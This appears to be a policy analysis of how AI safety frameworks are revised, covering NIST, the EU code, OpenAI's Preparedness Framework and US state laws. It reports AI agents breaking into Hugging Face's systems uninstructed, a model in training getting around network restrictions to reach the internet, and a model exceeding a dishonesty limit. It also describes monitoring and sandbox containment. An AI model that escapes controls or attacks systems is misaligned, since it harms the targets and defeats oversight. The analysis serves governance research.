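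As central rules became looser, university committees took over more of the approvals, and the 1978 revision required those committees to include people with no connection to the university. In the same year Joseph Califano, the health secretary, enlarged the national committee to 25 members and added people with knowledge of fields such as law, ethics and public health.

These new members arrived too late to shape the first relaxation of the guidelines, but they took part in the later, larger ones. Their participation shows at least that the NIH could defend its changes in front of people who had nothing to gain from the research. In 1982 the enlarged committee also rejected a proposal from two prominent biologists to make the guidelines voluntary. It was willing to add restraints when a different risk appeared. In the mid-1980s, after doctors began planning to insert genes into patients,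 it set up a new system of public review for those trials.

This looks like sound self-correction, though the scientists may have framed the risk too narrowly. Decades of experiments since then have caused no known outbreak, but the evidence available at the time is more useful for judging the review. Researchers had tried to make the feared event happen under controlled conditions and had published the result, which is much stronger evidence than the safe flights that reassured NASA about its shuttle seals. The NIH was also fortunate that the main fear was specific enough to test on mice. It is much harder to design a safe experiment to test whether an AI model will deceive its developers or speed up research beyond anyone's control.

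### Public frameworks for AI

Governments now have AI frameworks of their own to review. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and applies to organisations of all sizes that build or use AI. It groups its guidance on managing risks under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage.

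NIST calls its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) a living document and says it will review the framework regularly to decide whether it needs an update. In the original edition, NIST also promised a review with formal input from the AI community by 2028. Such a review could have examined whether organisations that used the framework had fewer accidents, or at least found more problems before release.

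The White House acted first, directing NIST in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In August 2026 NIST's website still described the revision as in progress. NIST has meanwhile started to add to the framework, releasing a concept note in April 2026 for a companion document on critical infrastructure such as power and water, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*.

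The White House decided on the three deletions and NIST has to carry them out, so they are not self-review. In its plan, the White House chose the deletions by subject, before NIST had reported any finding that those passages had failed or caused harm. An elected government is entitled to decide which values its agencies promote, and supporters of the change can argue that NIST had made political choices of its own in 2023. The practical loss may be small if the new version keeps the framework's separate guidance on harmful bias, but it will be larger if organisations conclude they no longer need to check, for example, whether a system spreads false information.

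NIST could still use the revision to address problems that users have found, and the 2023 text predates most of today's AI agents. Readers will be able to tell such changes from those the White House ordered only if NIST gives its reasons for each. A redline would help by showing what changed, but it would not show why.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which dates from July 2025, is at an earlier stage. Independent experts drafted it with contributions from developers, campaigners and academics. The European Commission and the member states judged it adequate in August 2025. Developers may sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

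The Act requires the Commission's AI Office and a board of national representatives to regularly evaluate whether the companies that sign the code are achieving its objectives. The AI Office must also encourage and facilitate revisions to the code "as appropriate", particularly as technical standards for AI emerge. The Act sets no interval for these revisions, so the Commission has more freedom over its code than developers have over their frameworks, which the code requires them to assess every year.

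By late 2026 the code had been in force for little more than a year, and the Commission had been able to enforce the underlying duties only since August. That is less experience than the IASB requires before reviewing an accounting standard. Waiting for two full years of enforcement would put the first well-informed review in the second half of 2028, when the code would apply to models that its drafters had never seen. The Commission could shorten the wait by deciding now what to measure, such as how often a developer's own tests missed a danger that outsiders later found, and collecting the figures from the start.

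## When does outside pressure lead to a revision?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Within weeks OpenAI had changed how it trains and tests its models, and on 18 August it announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. As of the start of December, it does not appear to have published the new version.

Outside pressure is anything other than an organisation's own opinion of a rule that makes it harder to leave the rule alone. It can come from an accident, bad press, a new law, a low grade on a public scorecard or a competitor's product launch. OpenAI is a useful case because it has faced all of these, but it is hard to tell which of them had an effect.

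### The 2025 revision

OpenAI first announced its framework in an update for the UK government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The update described the coming document and said OpenAI was setting up a dedicated team, called Preparedness, to run it. OpenAI published the Beta version that December. Before the Paris summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) listed the framework as progress on the voluntary commitments it had made at earlier summits.

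Version 2 came out two months later. OpenAI gave four reasons for it in the text: more capable models would soon need safeguards that took planning; more frequent releases called for automated tests; more companies were building advanced models, which made it more important for OpenAI to share its latest thinking; and OpenAI had learned from experience. Among these reasons, OpenAI mentioned no critic or government demand, though two concern the market. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised a sharper focus and stronger requirements, but Zhu counted far more loosened commitments than strengthened ones.

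In the revision, OpenAI sorted dangerous abilities into Tracked Categories, which have thresholds and required safeguards, and Research Categories, which it only studies further for now. To be tracked, a danger has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI removed persuasion, a tracked category in the Beta version, from the framework. It said that persuasion did not fit the framework's focus on severe harm, and that many problems with persuasion need society-wide solutions. It said it would handle the rest through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of covert influence operations.

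OpenAI announced that it had removed the persuasion threshold, and the change of scope was defensible because a document about mass casualties can reasonably be kept to that subject. But the criteria that excluded persuasion first appeared in the same revision, and OpenAI cited no finding that persuasive models were less dangerous than it had thought. The ban on political manipulation that replaced the threshold is also weaker, because it restricts what users may do, while a threshold can oblige OpenAI to hold back a model. The removal was a retreat for anyone who had relied on the threshold.

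A similar risk returned a year later in the Frontier Governance Framework, in which OpenAI covers "harmful manipulation".

OpenAI also split up its model autonomy category. It continued to track AI self-improvement but moved "long-range autonomy" to the Research Categories, saying that its accounts of how this could cause harm were not mature enough. It defined long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to. The move did not necessarily contribute to the attack, but it shows a weakness in requiring dangers to be measurable, because those that nobody can test yet get lighter treatment.

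Version 2 also added the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI reasons that such a release could make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would achieve less. Before adjusting them, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the release has happened. It must also meet the condition on overall risk, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and share information to show that they are.

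OpenAI decides whether it has met these conditions, and it is easy to be more protective than a careless competitor. Suppose three developers have safeguards that score 10, and one of them drops to 3. The other two could drop to 4 and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk would stop them, and it would be the hardest one for outsiders to check.

OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when judging whether a model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but the clause's other conditions do not apply.

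### From the break-in to the promised rewrite

OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team in July, the month of the break-in. According to Constantin, the company described this as streamlining before a possible stock-market listing.

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* explains that a model is at this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. Astra had played no part in the break-in, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model, tightens controls*.

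On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in and, "separately", the evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. The company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it meant to release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run.

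Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI stressed that its new safety measures were part of a broader tightening as models improved, not simply a reaction to the break-in. Both Axios and Constantin described most of the framework as dating from 2023. That understates how much the previous revision changed, since by Zhu's count it left only nine of the 41 original commitments unchanged.

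### What had changed by December

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Practice or text? |
|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then allowed this again in a more restricted form | Practice |
| 7 August | Extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools | Practice |
| 18 August | Announced the training pauses and the rewrite | Practice, and a promise of new text |
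| September | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days | Practice |
| 29 October | Revised the Model Spec | Text, but not the safety framework |
| 16 November | Announced the start of assessments by outside organisations working inside the company | Practice |
| 18 November | Published an account of its safeguards | A description of practice |

The evidence that OpenAI had not replaced the framework is indirect but consistent. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, it linked to the framework of April 2025. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that on 5 November OpenAI rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, Critical, up from High for its predecessor, so it was still using the old levels. The October revision changed the Model Spec, which sets out values such as honesty and has a different purpose from the Preparedness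 Framework, so it was not the promised revision. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes a reorganisation around five such values.

In its account of 18 November, OpenAI says it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of their own test environments. It also says it now monitors every internal use of a model with tools, has introduced safety cases, and asks for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the account, adds that OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. The report also says the September pause began after a model in training got around the network restrictions and reached the internet.

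Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers, and that the stricter security has significantly delayed research. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have chosen measures that used less computing power and delayed research less.

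But OpenAI has not written the measures into the Preparedness Framework, so it could drop them without following the framework's amendment procedure. If it reconnected its training systems to the internet next year, it would not need to record the change in the framework's changelog. Managers will be most tempted to relax the expensive measures once public attention fades.

The delay leaves a gap where the framework is most needed. Version 2 does not describe the safeguards that a Critical model requires. OpenAI discussed them in its September post about Astra, but that post is not part of the framework.

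### Which pressure led to the rewrite?

The break-in best explains the changes in practice, because the remedies closely match the failure. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring when it trains and tests comparable models. It wrote in November that the incident showed why it should not rely on isolated test environments alone. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that the incident made the company realise its safety assumptions were too weak.

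The break-in also gave OpenAI a reason to change the text. For models below Critical, version 2 requires security controls during development but most other safeguards only for deployment. The agents did their damage during a test, and the unreleased model among them had not yet been deployed.

Astra's abilities explain the decision to rewrite the framework at least as well as the agent's escape does. OpenAI had said in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before a model reached Critical, so it would have had reason to write a new version for Astra even if no agent had escaped. It announced the rewrite eleven days after saying Astra might be at that level. The April 2025 document, written fifteen months before the incident, therefore gives some support to OpenAI's statement that the incident was not the only reason.

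However, the plan was not far advanced. If OpenAI had been preparing the update all along, it should have had a text ready by 1 September. Companies also have a reason to play down outside pressure, because restraint looks better when it seems planned. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that cites TechCrunch, says Anthropic described its six-week training delay as independent of any safety incidents. Either company may have been telling the truth, but neither statement is strong evidence.

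There is less evidence that press coverage leads to revisions. According to The Business Times, OpenAI's announcement of 7 August followed a Reuters exclusive about further escapes by its agents. The exclusive may have led OpenAI to speak publicly sooner. But the announcement was about tests of Astra from the previous few days, and OpenAI's own rules would have required it to act on those anyway.

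Legislators clearly prompted OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, but OpenAI published it in May, before the break-in. No comparable evidence connects legislators with the August decision. The end of the preparedness team is another possible cause, since people who inherit a document often want to rewrite it.

On this evidence, Astra probably made a new text necessary and the break-in made it urgent. The rewritten framework should help test this, because we would expect each source of pressure to produce different changes.

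| Possible source of pressure | What would point to it in the new text |
|---|---|
| The break-in | Strict safeguards for testing models below Critical; long-range autonomy as a tracked category |
| Astra's abilities | Detailed safeguards for developing Critical models |
| Critics of the GPT-5.3-Codex release | Clear wording on when a High model needs safeguards against acting on its own |
| Scorecards | Numerical thresholds and compulsory independent audits |
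| Competitors | Easier conditions for matching a competitor's weaker safeguards |

### Scorecards, petitions, customers and investors

Public scorecards have had little visible effect on the frameworks they grade. Stelling and colleagues published detailed suggestions for every developer in 2025, and OpenAI has not issued a new Preparedness Framework since. xAI and Google DeepMind revised theirs during the scoring, but the changes lowered several of their marks.

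Google DeepMind's version 3.1, from April 2026, is a better candidate for a revision prompted by outside pressure, because the company tightened several rules after the scores appeared. But it did not restore the "2x" in its threshold for AI research, although the researchers had pointed out its removal. Restoring it would have taken only a few words, so it would have been an easy place to start if the company had been trying to improve its score.

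In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute criticised the leading frameworks for lacking truly independent audits. That November, four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) began evaluating OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models, according to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This may have been a response to the criticism, but many other people had also been asking for outside scrutiny. In August, for example, the security specialist John Strand told Infosecurity Magazine that AI companies could not be trusted to police themselves and needed "meaningful oversight and accountability".

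Scorecards may also encourage developers to write more without committing to more. The index found the updated frameworks fuller but still weak, which is roughly what we would expect if companies were adding the provisions that graders look for and avoiding the burdensome ones.

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 technology employees signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown in the most advanced AI development. OpenAI slowed some of its training in the same period, but the petition may not have been the reason. According to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026), an AFP report, break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had prompted the petition, and these could also have led OpenAI to slow its training. The signatories were also asking for government action, so even complete success would not necessarily have changed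 a company's framework.

Staff can still influence a framework without a petition. Employees who understand a rule can object to a draft long before outsiders see it, and the company may change the draft without telling anyone. OpenAI's loss of a dedicated preparedness team may have weakened this pressure, depending on where its members went.

Revisions that followed from a demand by customers or investors are hard to find. When OpenAI published version 2, it thanked outside researchers and "industry peers" for their contributions, but did not mention customers or investors. Investors evidently tolerated Anthropic's training delay, since its shares rose on the day of the announcement, but that does not mean they had asked for it. If OpenAI did reorganise its safety staff to prepare for a listing, investors' expectations may have worked against the framework.

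Customers may also want looser rules. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and security firms have good reason to want such a tool. Nick Mo, who runs a security firm, told Infosecurity Magazine that attackers already use freely available models with their safeguards removed, and that restricting legitimate customers makes defence harder. A developer might be right to relax its access rules in response, even though it would be giving way to outside pressure.

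### Competition can push either way

A competitor's example can strengthen a framework. OpenAI borrowed from both Anthropic and Meta, though neither had any power over it, because published frameworks make good ideas easy to copy.

Competition has also given developers a reason to promise less. Within a year, OpenAI added its clause about competitors, Google DeepMind made a similar allowance and Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause. They may have been responding to the same market rather than copying one another. But each company can now cite the others' conduct to explain the limits of its own promises, which gives the least careful developer some influence over all of them.

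OpenAI described this pressure in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. The company wrote that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and complained that it increasingly makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

That complaint is hard to reconcile with the clause, which lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that a competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI will rarely be able to confirm this if it does not know what standards its competitors follow. So either the condition restrains OpenAI more than it appears to, or OpenAI will have to interpret it loosely.

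OpenAI wants shared standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind. It proposes requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. These thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But InfoCom reports that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's own figures. According to the same report, Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

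OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also cites the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for stricter standards across the industry. OpenAI may sincerely want these standards and also benefit from them, because a rule that binds every developer removes much of the competitive disadvantage of following it. The incident has so far led to more detailed proposals for industry-wide rules than published changes to OpenAI's own framework.

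### What would show that pressure caused a revision?

The timing of a revision is, on its own, very weak evidence that outside pressure caused it, because AI developers are under pressure almost all the time. Suppose a year contains six notable events, such as incidents, petitions and scorecards, spaced two months apart. Every revision that year will come within two months of one of them, even if the developers ignore them all.

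The evidence that outside pressure caused a revision is stronger if the change meets a specific demand, especially one the company had previously resisted, and if similar developers that didn't face the pressure didn't change their rules. The best evidence would be earlier drafts and internal messages showing what the company had planned before the pressure began. Investigators obtained that kind of evidence about the American Psychological Association, but only after a scandal.

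Evidence that outside pressure led to a revision is rare for AI frameworks. The closest example is version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, in which the company reworded passages that readers had found unclear, but the changes were small.

A company's statement that outsiders caused a change can mislead, because the company may have already wanted the change and used outside pressure as an excuse. Microsoft may have done this when it cited regulation as a reason for making its framework discussions less frequent.

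If OpenAI has a dated draft of its new framework from before July 2026, publishing it alongside the finished version would help to show what the break-in changed.

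## What does legal power add to a review?

California can fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but not for writing a weak one, as long as the framework covers the topics the law lists. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027. Only the European Union can hold a developer to a standard that someone else wrote, and it has been able to enforce that standard only since August 2026.

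### What developers must do

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. Its rules on frameworks apply to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", a term the law does not define, they have 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

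SB 53 does not specify how thorough a review must be or what counts as a good justification. The 30-day deadline for publishing changes also leaves a gap. If Calder, the invented developer, loosened its threshold for biological weapons on 1 March and released a model under the new rule the next day, it could wait until 31 March to publish the change. The Attorney General might argue that the old text still bound Calder on the day of the release, but the law does not settle the question.

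Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. This ban could in principle cover a justification that presents a weaker rule as a stronger one, but the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Legislators added that exemption in late amendments that also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis from the California Legislature.

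New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) repeats California's yearly review and 30-day justification almost word for word. It is slightly more demanding about content, because developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California requires them to describe only how they approach it. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These limits were $10 million and $30 million before the legislature amended the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

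Illinois goes further than either. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the state's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) adds that developers must update their frameworks every year and that the law includes rules on publishing audit results. A draft of California's SB 53 would have required similar audits from 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law does not include them.

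The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of very large-scale harm. The safety chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least every 12 months after putting a model on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think that the framework, or their adherence to it, has become seriously inadequate. The code gives serious incidents and near misses as examples, so the break-in at Hugging Face probably obliged OpenAI to assess its framework early. SB 53 has no similar requirement for early assessments.

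In the assessment under the EU code, the developer considers whether its framework suits its current models and those it expects to build over the next 12 months, and lists any breaches and the reasons for them. Every update needs a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated". Within five business days of confirming an update, the developer must give the full text to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

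The public may see less than the AI Office does. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as a "publicly available summary" of its EU framework, so the full version could explain changes that outsiders never learn about. California also lets developers redact their published frameworks, for example to protect trade secrets, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the unredacted text for five years.

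Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on these developers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards and, if necessary, restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, 300 times California's limit for a single violation.

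### Which powers reach the content?

| What the law can make a developer do | Where | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Review its framework | California, New York, Illinois, EU code | What the review finds, and usually whether the text changes |
| Explain its changes | California, New York, EU code | Which reasons to give, and in how much detail |
| Obey its own text | California, New York, Illinois | What the text requires |
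| Meet a standard set by someone else | EU AI Act and code | How to meet the standard, subject to the Commission's judgement |

The American power to make a developer obey its own framework is useful because it should discourage the company from quietly ignoring what it wrote. It does not stop the company from weakening the framework, since a developer can amend a rule it does not want to follow. In California, the developer then has to give a reason for the change and obey the new rule.

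California's law lists ten topics that a framework must address, including thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors. The developer describes its approach to each, and that approach can be modest. In its compliance document, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". This describes an approach to outside assessment, but the company would find it difficult to breach.

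An outside standard can require a company to assess a risk that its own review dropped. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, after its own review. The EU code then named harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, and OpenAI included that risk in the compliance document it published in 2026. Anthropic also added early risk tiers for harmful manipulation to its compliance document in March 2026, according to the changelog that Zhu reproduces.

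However, the code has so far done more to bring manipulation back as a subject than to produce firm rules about it. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and has set no tiers for it, though it has three tiers for each of the other risks. It argues that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand, and that could well be true of influence campaigns that develop over months. The Commission can disagree with OpenAI's judgement in the EU, whereas in California that judgement would be final.

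Even the EU lets developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk, though they have to justify them. The EU's code also requires frameworks to be "state-of-the-art", a standard that should rise as the best developers improve. But if most developers loosen a rule at the same time, the Commission may find it harder to show that the stricter version is still the state of the art.

### Does a penalty lead developers to promise less?

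A law that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less. If Calder promises to test every model for six weeks and stops after four, the Attorney General can sue. A case would be much harder to win if Calder had promised only "appropriate testing".

The fines are too small to explain much caution. Suppose Calder thinks there is a 10% chance that it will break a particular promise, and a 50% chance that the Attorney General would then sue and win the full $1 million. The expected fine is 0.1 × 0.5 × $1 million = $50,000, which is small next to the $40 million the company could save by launching a model early. But Calder's lawyers may worry more about the lawsuit itself, which would bring bad press and might force the company to hand over internal documents.

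The share of changes that weaken commitments has not clearly risen since SB 53 took effect. By Zhu's count, 78% of the traced changes before January 2026 loosened a commitment, compared with 72% afterwards. This is evidence against a large effect from the law, but the two periods include different companies, and most of the documents studied are voluntary frameworks that may not be the ones the law enforces.

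xAI's limit on dishonesty is a better candidate. On 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI reissued its framework under a title that closely matched the law's term, "frontier AI framework". This version still included the MASK limit. Six months later xAI replaced the number with a statement that it applies "systemic risk acceptance criteria", a phrase from the EU code. An enforceable number had given way to regulatory language that is far harder to check. But xAI had already released a model that exceeded the limit in 2025, before any penalty applied, so it may have wanted to remove the number anyway.

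The law can also lower a company's standards by setting a minimum that the company can settle for. Microsoft may be an example, since it attributed its less frequent framework discussions to regulation.

### Why some developers have two frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a compliance document alongside their voluntary framework. OpenAI designed its Frontier Governance Framework to meet "baseline legal requirements" and names it as its framework for SB 53. The separate Preparedness Framework describes OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

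OpenAI makes at least one much stronger promise in the voluntary document, to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The compliance document's top tier for cyberattacks closely matches Critical but carries no explicit requirement to halt. In that document, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, which leaves it more room for judgement during development.

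If OpenAI broke its promise to halt, the Attorney General would first have to show that the Preparedness Framework counts as a framework under SB 53. That argument might succeed, because the law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the Preparedness Framework fairly well regardless of what OpenAI calls it. The ban on misleading statements might also apply. But either case would be harder than enforcing a promise in the document that OpenAI has designated as its SB 53 framework.

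Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework closely follows the company's voluntary policy, as its changelog shows. Anthropic revised the threshold for automated research in its Responsible Scaling Policy on 8 July 2026, then changed the compliance framework to match on 24 July. Making the framework enforceable does little to preserve an earlier version if Anthropic can update it within weeks of revising its voluntary policy.

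Some commitments also became less specific when they moved into Anthropic's compliance document. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic planned security audits that it expected to include sample checks of its controls and tests by "industry-renowned" experts. Zhu traces this commitment to a statement in the compliance document that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". The new wording requires less, but a court can probably enforce it, whereas nobody outside Anthropic could enforce the old version.

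Companies can have innocent reasons to keep two documents. OpenAI's compliance document takes its lower bar for severe harm from SB 53, and a company may want different definitions for its own research, which OpenAI says is part of why it keeps both. A separate voluntary document may even let a company promise more, because its lawyers worry less about each sentence. The evidence is consistent with developers keeping their boldest promises in the documents least likely to expose them to penalties, but it does not show that they promise less in total.

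### Inspection and threat

Research on other industries suggests that inspection matters a great deal. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had formally committed to look for their own violations and report them. The study examined when such commitments led to better compliance and when they were only symbolic.

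Facilities were more likely to carry out their commitments if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can build on a company's willingness to behave well, but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

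On this evidence, SB 53 relies on the less helpful of the two approaches, because it threatens developers with penalties if they do not adopt a framework but does not provide for routine inspection. Illinois' audits and the Commission's power to evaluate models should come closer to the surveillance in the study. The finding about poor compliers is also discouraging, because self-regulation may work worst for the developers that most need restraint.

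The comparison is limited because the study was observational and regulators do not choose at random which plants to watch. More importantly, the facilities were policing their own compliance with rules the government had written. An AI developer writes its own framework, so under close inspection it could become better at following the framework while also making it easier to follow.

### A duty to list every change

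Zhu proposes a legal remedy for unannounced changes. Developers would have to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. California requires developers to explain why a framework changed, and the EU changelog covers both how and why, but a developer can satisfy both in general terms. The share of unannounced changes did not fall after SB 53 took effect.

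Anthropic's version 3.0, from February 2026, shows what such a list would add. These are five of the 86 entries it would have needed:

| Commitment in version 2.2 | What happened to it in version 3.0 | Direction | What readers learned from Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause training if a model matches one that needs ASL-3 security and the security is not ready | Delay only in certain competitive situations | Looser | That Anthropic was giving up its unilateral pause |
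| Delete a model's weights as a last resort if they cannot be secured | Removed | Looser | That it was dropping firm unilateral promises in general |
| Carry out a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of improvements | Risk Reports every three to six months | Looser | The new schedule, but not the lost trigger |
| Keep a list of other capabilities that may need stronger safeguards | Removed | Looser | Nothing |
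| Plan detailed independent security audits | A more general statement in the compliance document | Moved | Nothing |

A security specialist could read this table in a minute and ask Anthropic why it no longer promised to delete weights it could not protect. There may be a good answer, since deleting a model is drastic and the company may have found better ways to secure one. But few readers would have known to ask, because Anthropic did not mention this promise by name.

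The full list would not be a great burden. At 40 words each, its 86 entries would take about 3,400 words, roughly a quarter of the length of the account Anthropic published. The company must already know most of the changes, and an AI model could produce a first draft for staff to correct.

Deciding what belongs on the list is a more serious difficulty. A company's lawyers could read "material" narrowly, as they already can under SB 53. A regulator could adopt Zhu's six tests, such as whether a change affects what triggers a commitment or how binding the commitment is. The AI models that coded the study disagreed mostly about which changes counted as announced, and that question would no longer matter if developers had to list every change. But unlike those models, a developer has a stake in the results.

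Some changes also both tighten and loosen a framework. Anthropic's 2026 threshold for new biological weapons, for example, became easier to cross in one respect and harder in another. A developer should be able to label such a change "mixed" and describe both parts, because if it had to choose one label, it would probably choose the more flattering one.

A redline alone does not seem enough to satisfy the duty, although Zhu suggests that it would do so automatically. Readers of the redline for Anthropic's version 3.1, for example, had to separate nine substantive edits from six editorial ones and work out whether some of them strengthened or weakened the framework. A redline is very useful for checking whether a list of changes is complete, but readers would still need the list. Zhu also acknowledges the risk that developers will comply in form only, by marking every edit and leaving readers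 to find the ones that matter.

The duty might discourage good corrections too. A company that feared headlines about a page of entries marked "looser" might keep a useless rule or avoid specific rules in future. Developers could reduce this problem by putting a reason beside each entry. That would also improve on the current justifications, because a company would have to defend each change separately instead of covering dozens with one argument about flexibility.

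The proposal would also help auditors. Suppose Calder drops its laboratory trials in November 2027 and an Illinois auditor arrives in January. The auditor compares Calder's conduct with the current framework, which no longer mentions trials, and finds nothing wrong. Zhu points out that an auditor who sees only the current text accepts every unannounced change as the new baseline. With a complete list of changes, the auditor could at least report that Calder passed a weaker test than the year before.

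Europe's AI Office could check for unreported changes without a new law. It already receives every signatory's updates, so it could compare the versions and ask about any change missing from the changelog. It could not catch a developer that changed its practice without changing the text.

### Enforcement so far

By the start of December 2026, neither California nor the Commission appears to have publicly penalised a developer over its safety framework. New York and Illinois could not have done so, because their laws had not yet taken effect. The Commission had held its powers for only four months, and regulators often settle problems privately before they announce a case.

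California has had longer to enforce its law, SB 53, and xAI's June revision of its safety framework looks like an obvious test. Zhu counted 44 material changes in the revision and found no explanation from the company. If SB 53 covers xAI and the revision was a material modification, xAI had to publish a justification by the end of July. It may have published one that Zhu did not find, or it may dispute that the law required one. But the Attorney General could investigate this without any technical judgement about AI risk, since the main question is whether xAI published a justification.

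Most breaches would be hard to see from outside, so enforcement will depend heavily on employees. SB 53 protects staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for internal reports. From January 2027 the Attorney General's office must publish a yearly summary of the reports it receives from these employees. The summary will be anonymised, so it may show that staff are raising concerns without revealing which company they work for or whether that company broke its framework.

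## Does technical expertise from outside change the result?

Outside experts have led AI developers to fix particular safeguards and rewrite parts of their risk reports, but there is little public evidence that they have led a developer to tighten a threshold.

Outside experts start at a disadvantage. To judge whether a threshold for biological weapons is set correctly, they have to understand both laboratory work and how a model's test results can mislead. They also need the model, the raw results and a record of the tests that staff tried and abandoned, and the company holds nearly all of this.

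### What a reviewer needs

Besides expertise, a reviewer needs access to the evidence, independence from the developer, and the authority to get findings acted on. A reviewer who lacks any one of these may change nothing, as illustrated by the example of Calder, the invented developer whose written biology test misses what its new model can do in a laboratory.

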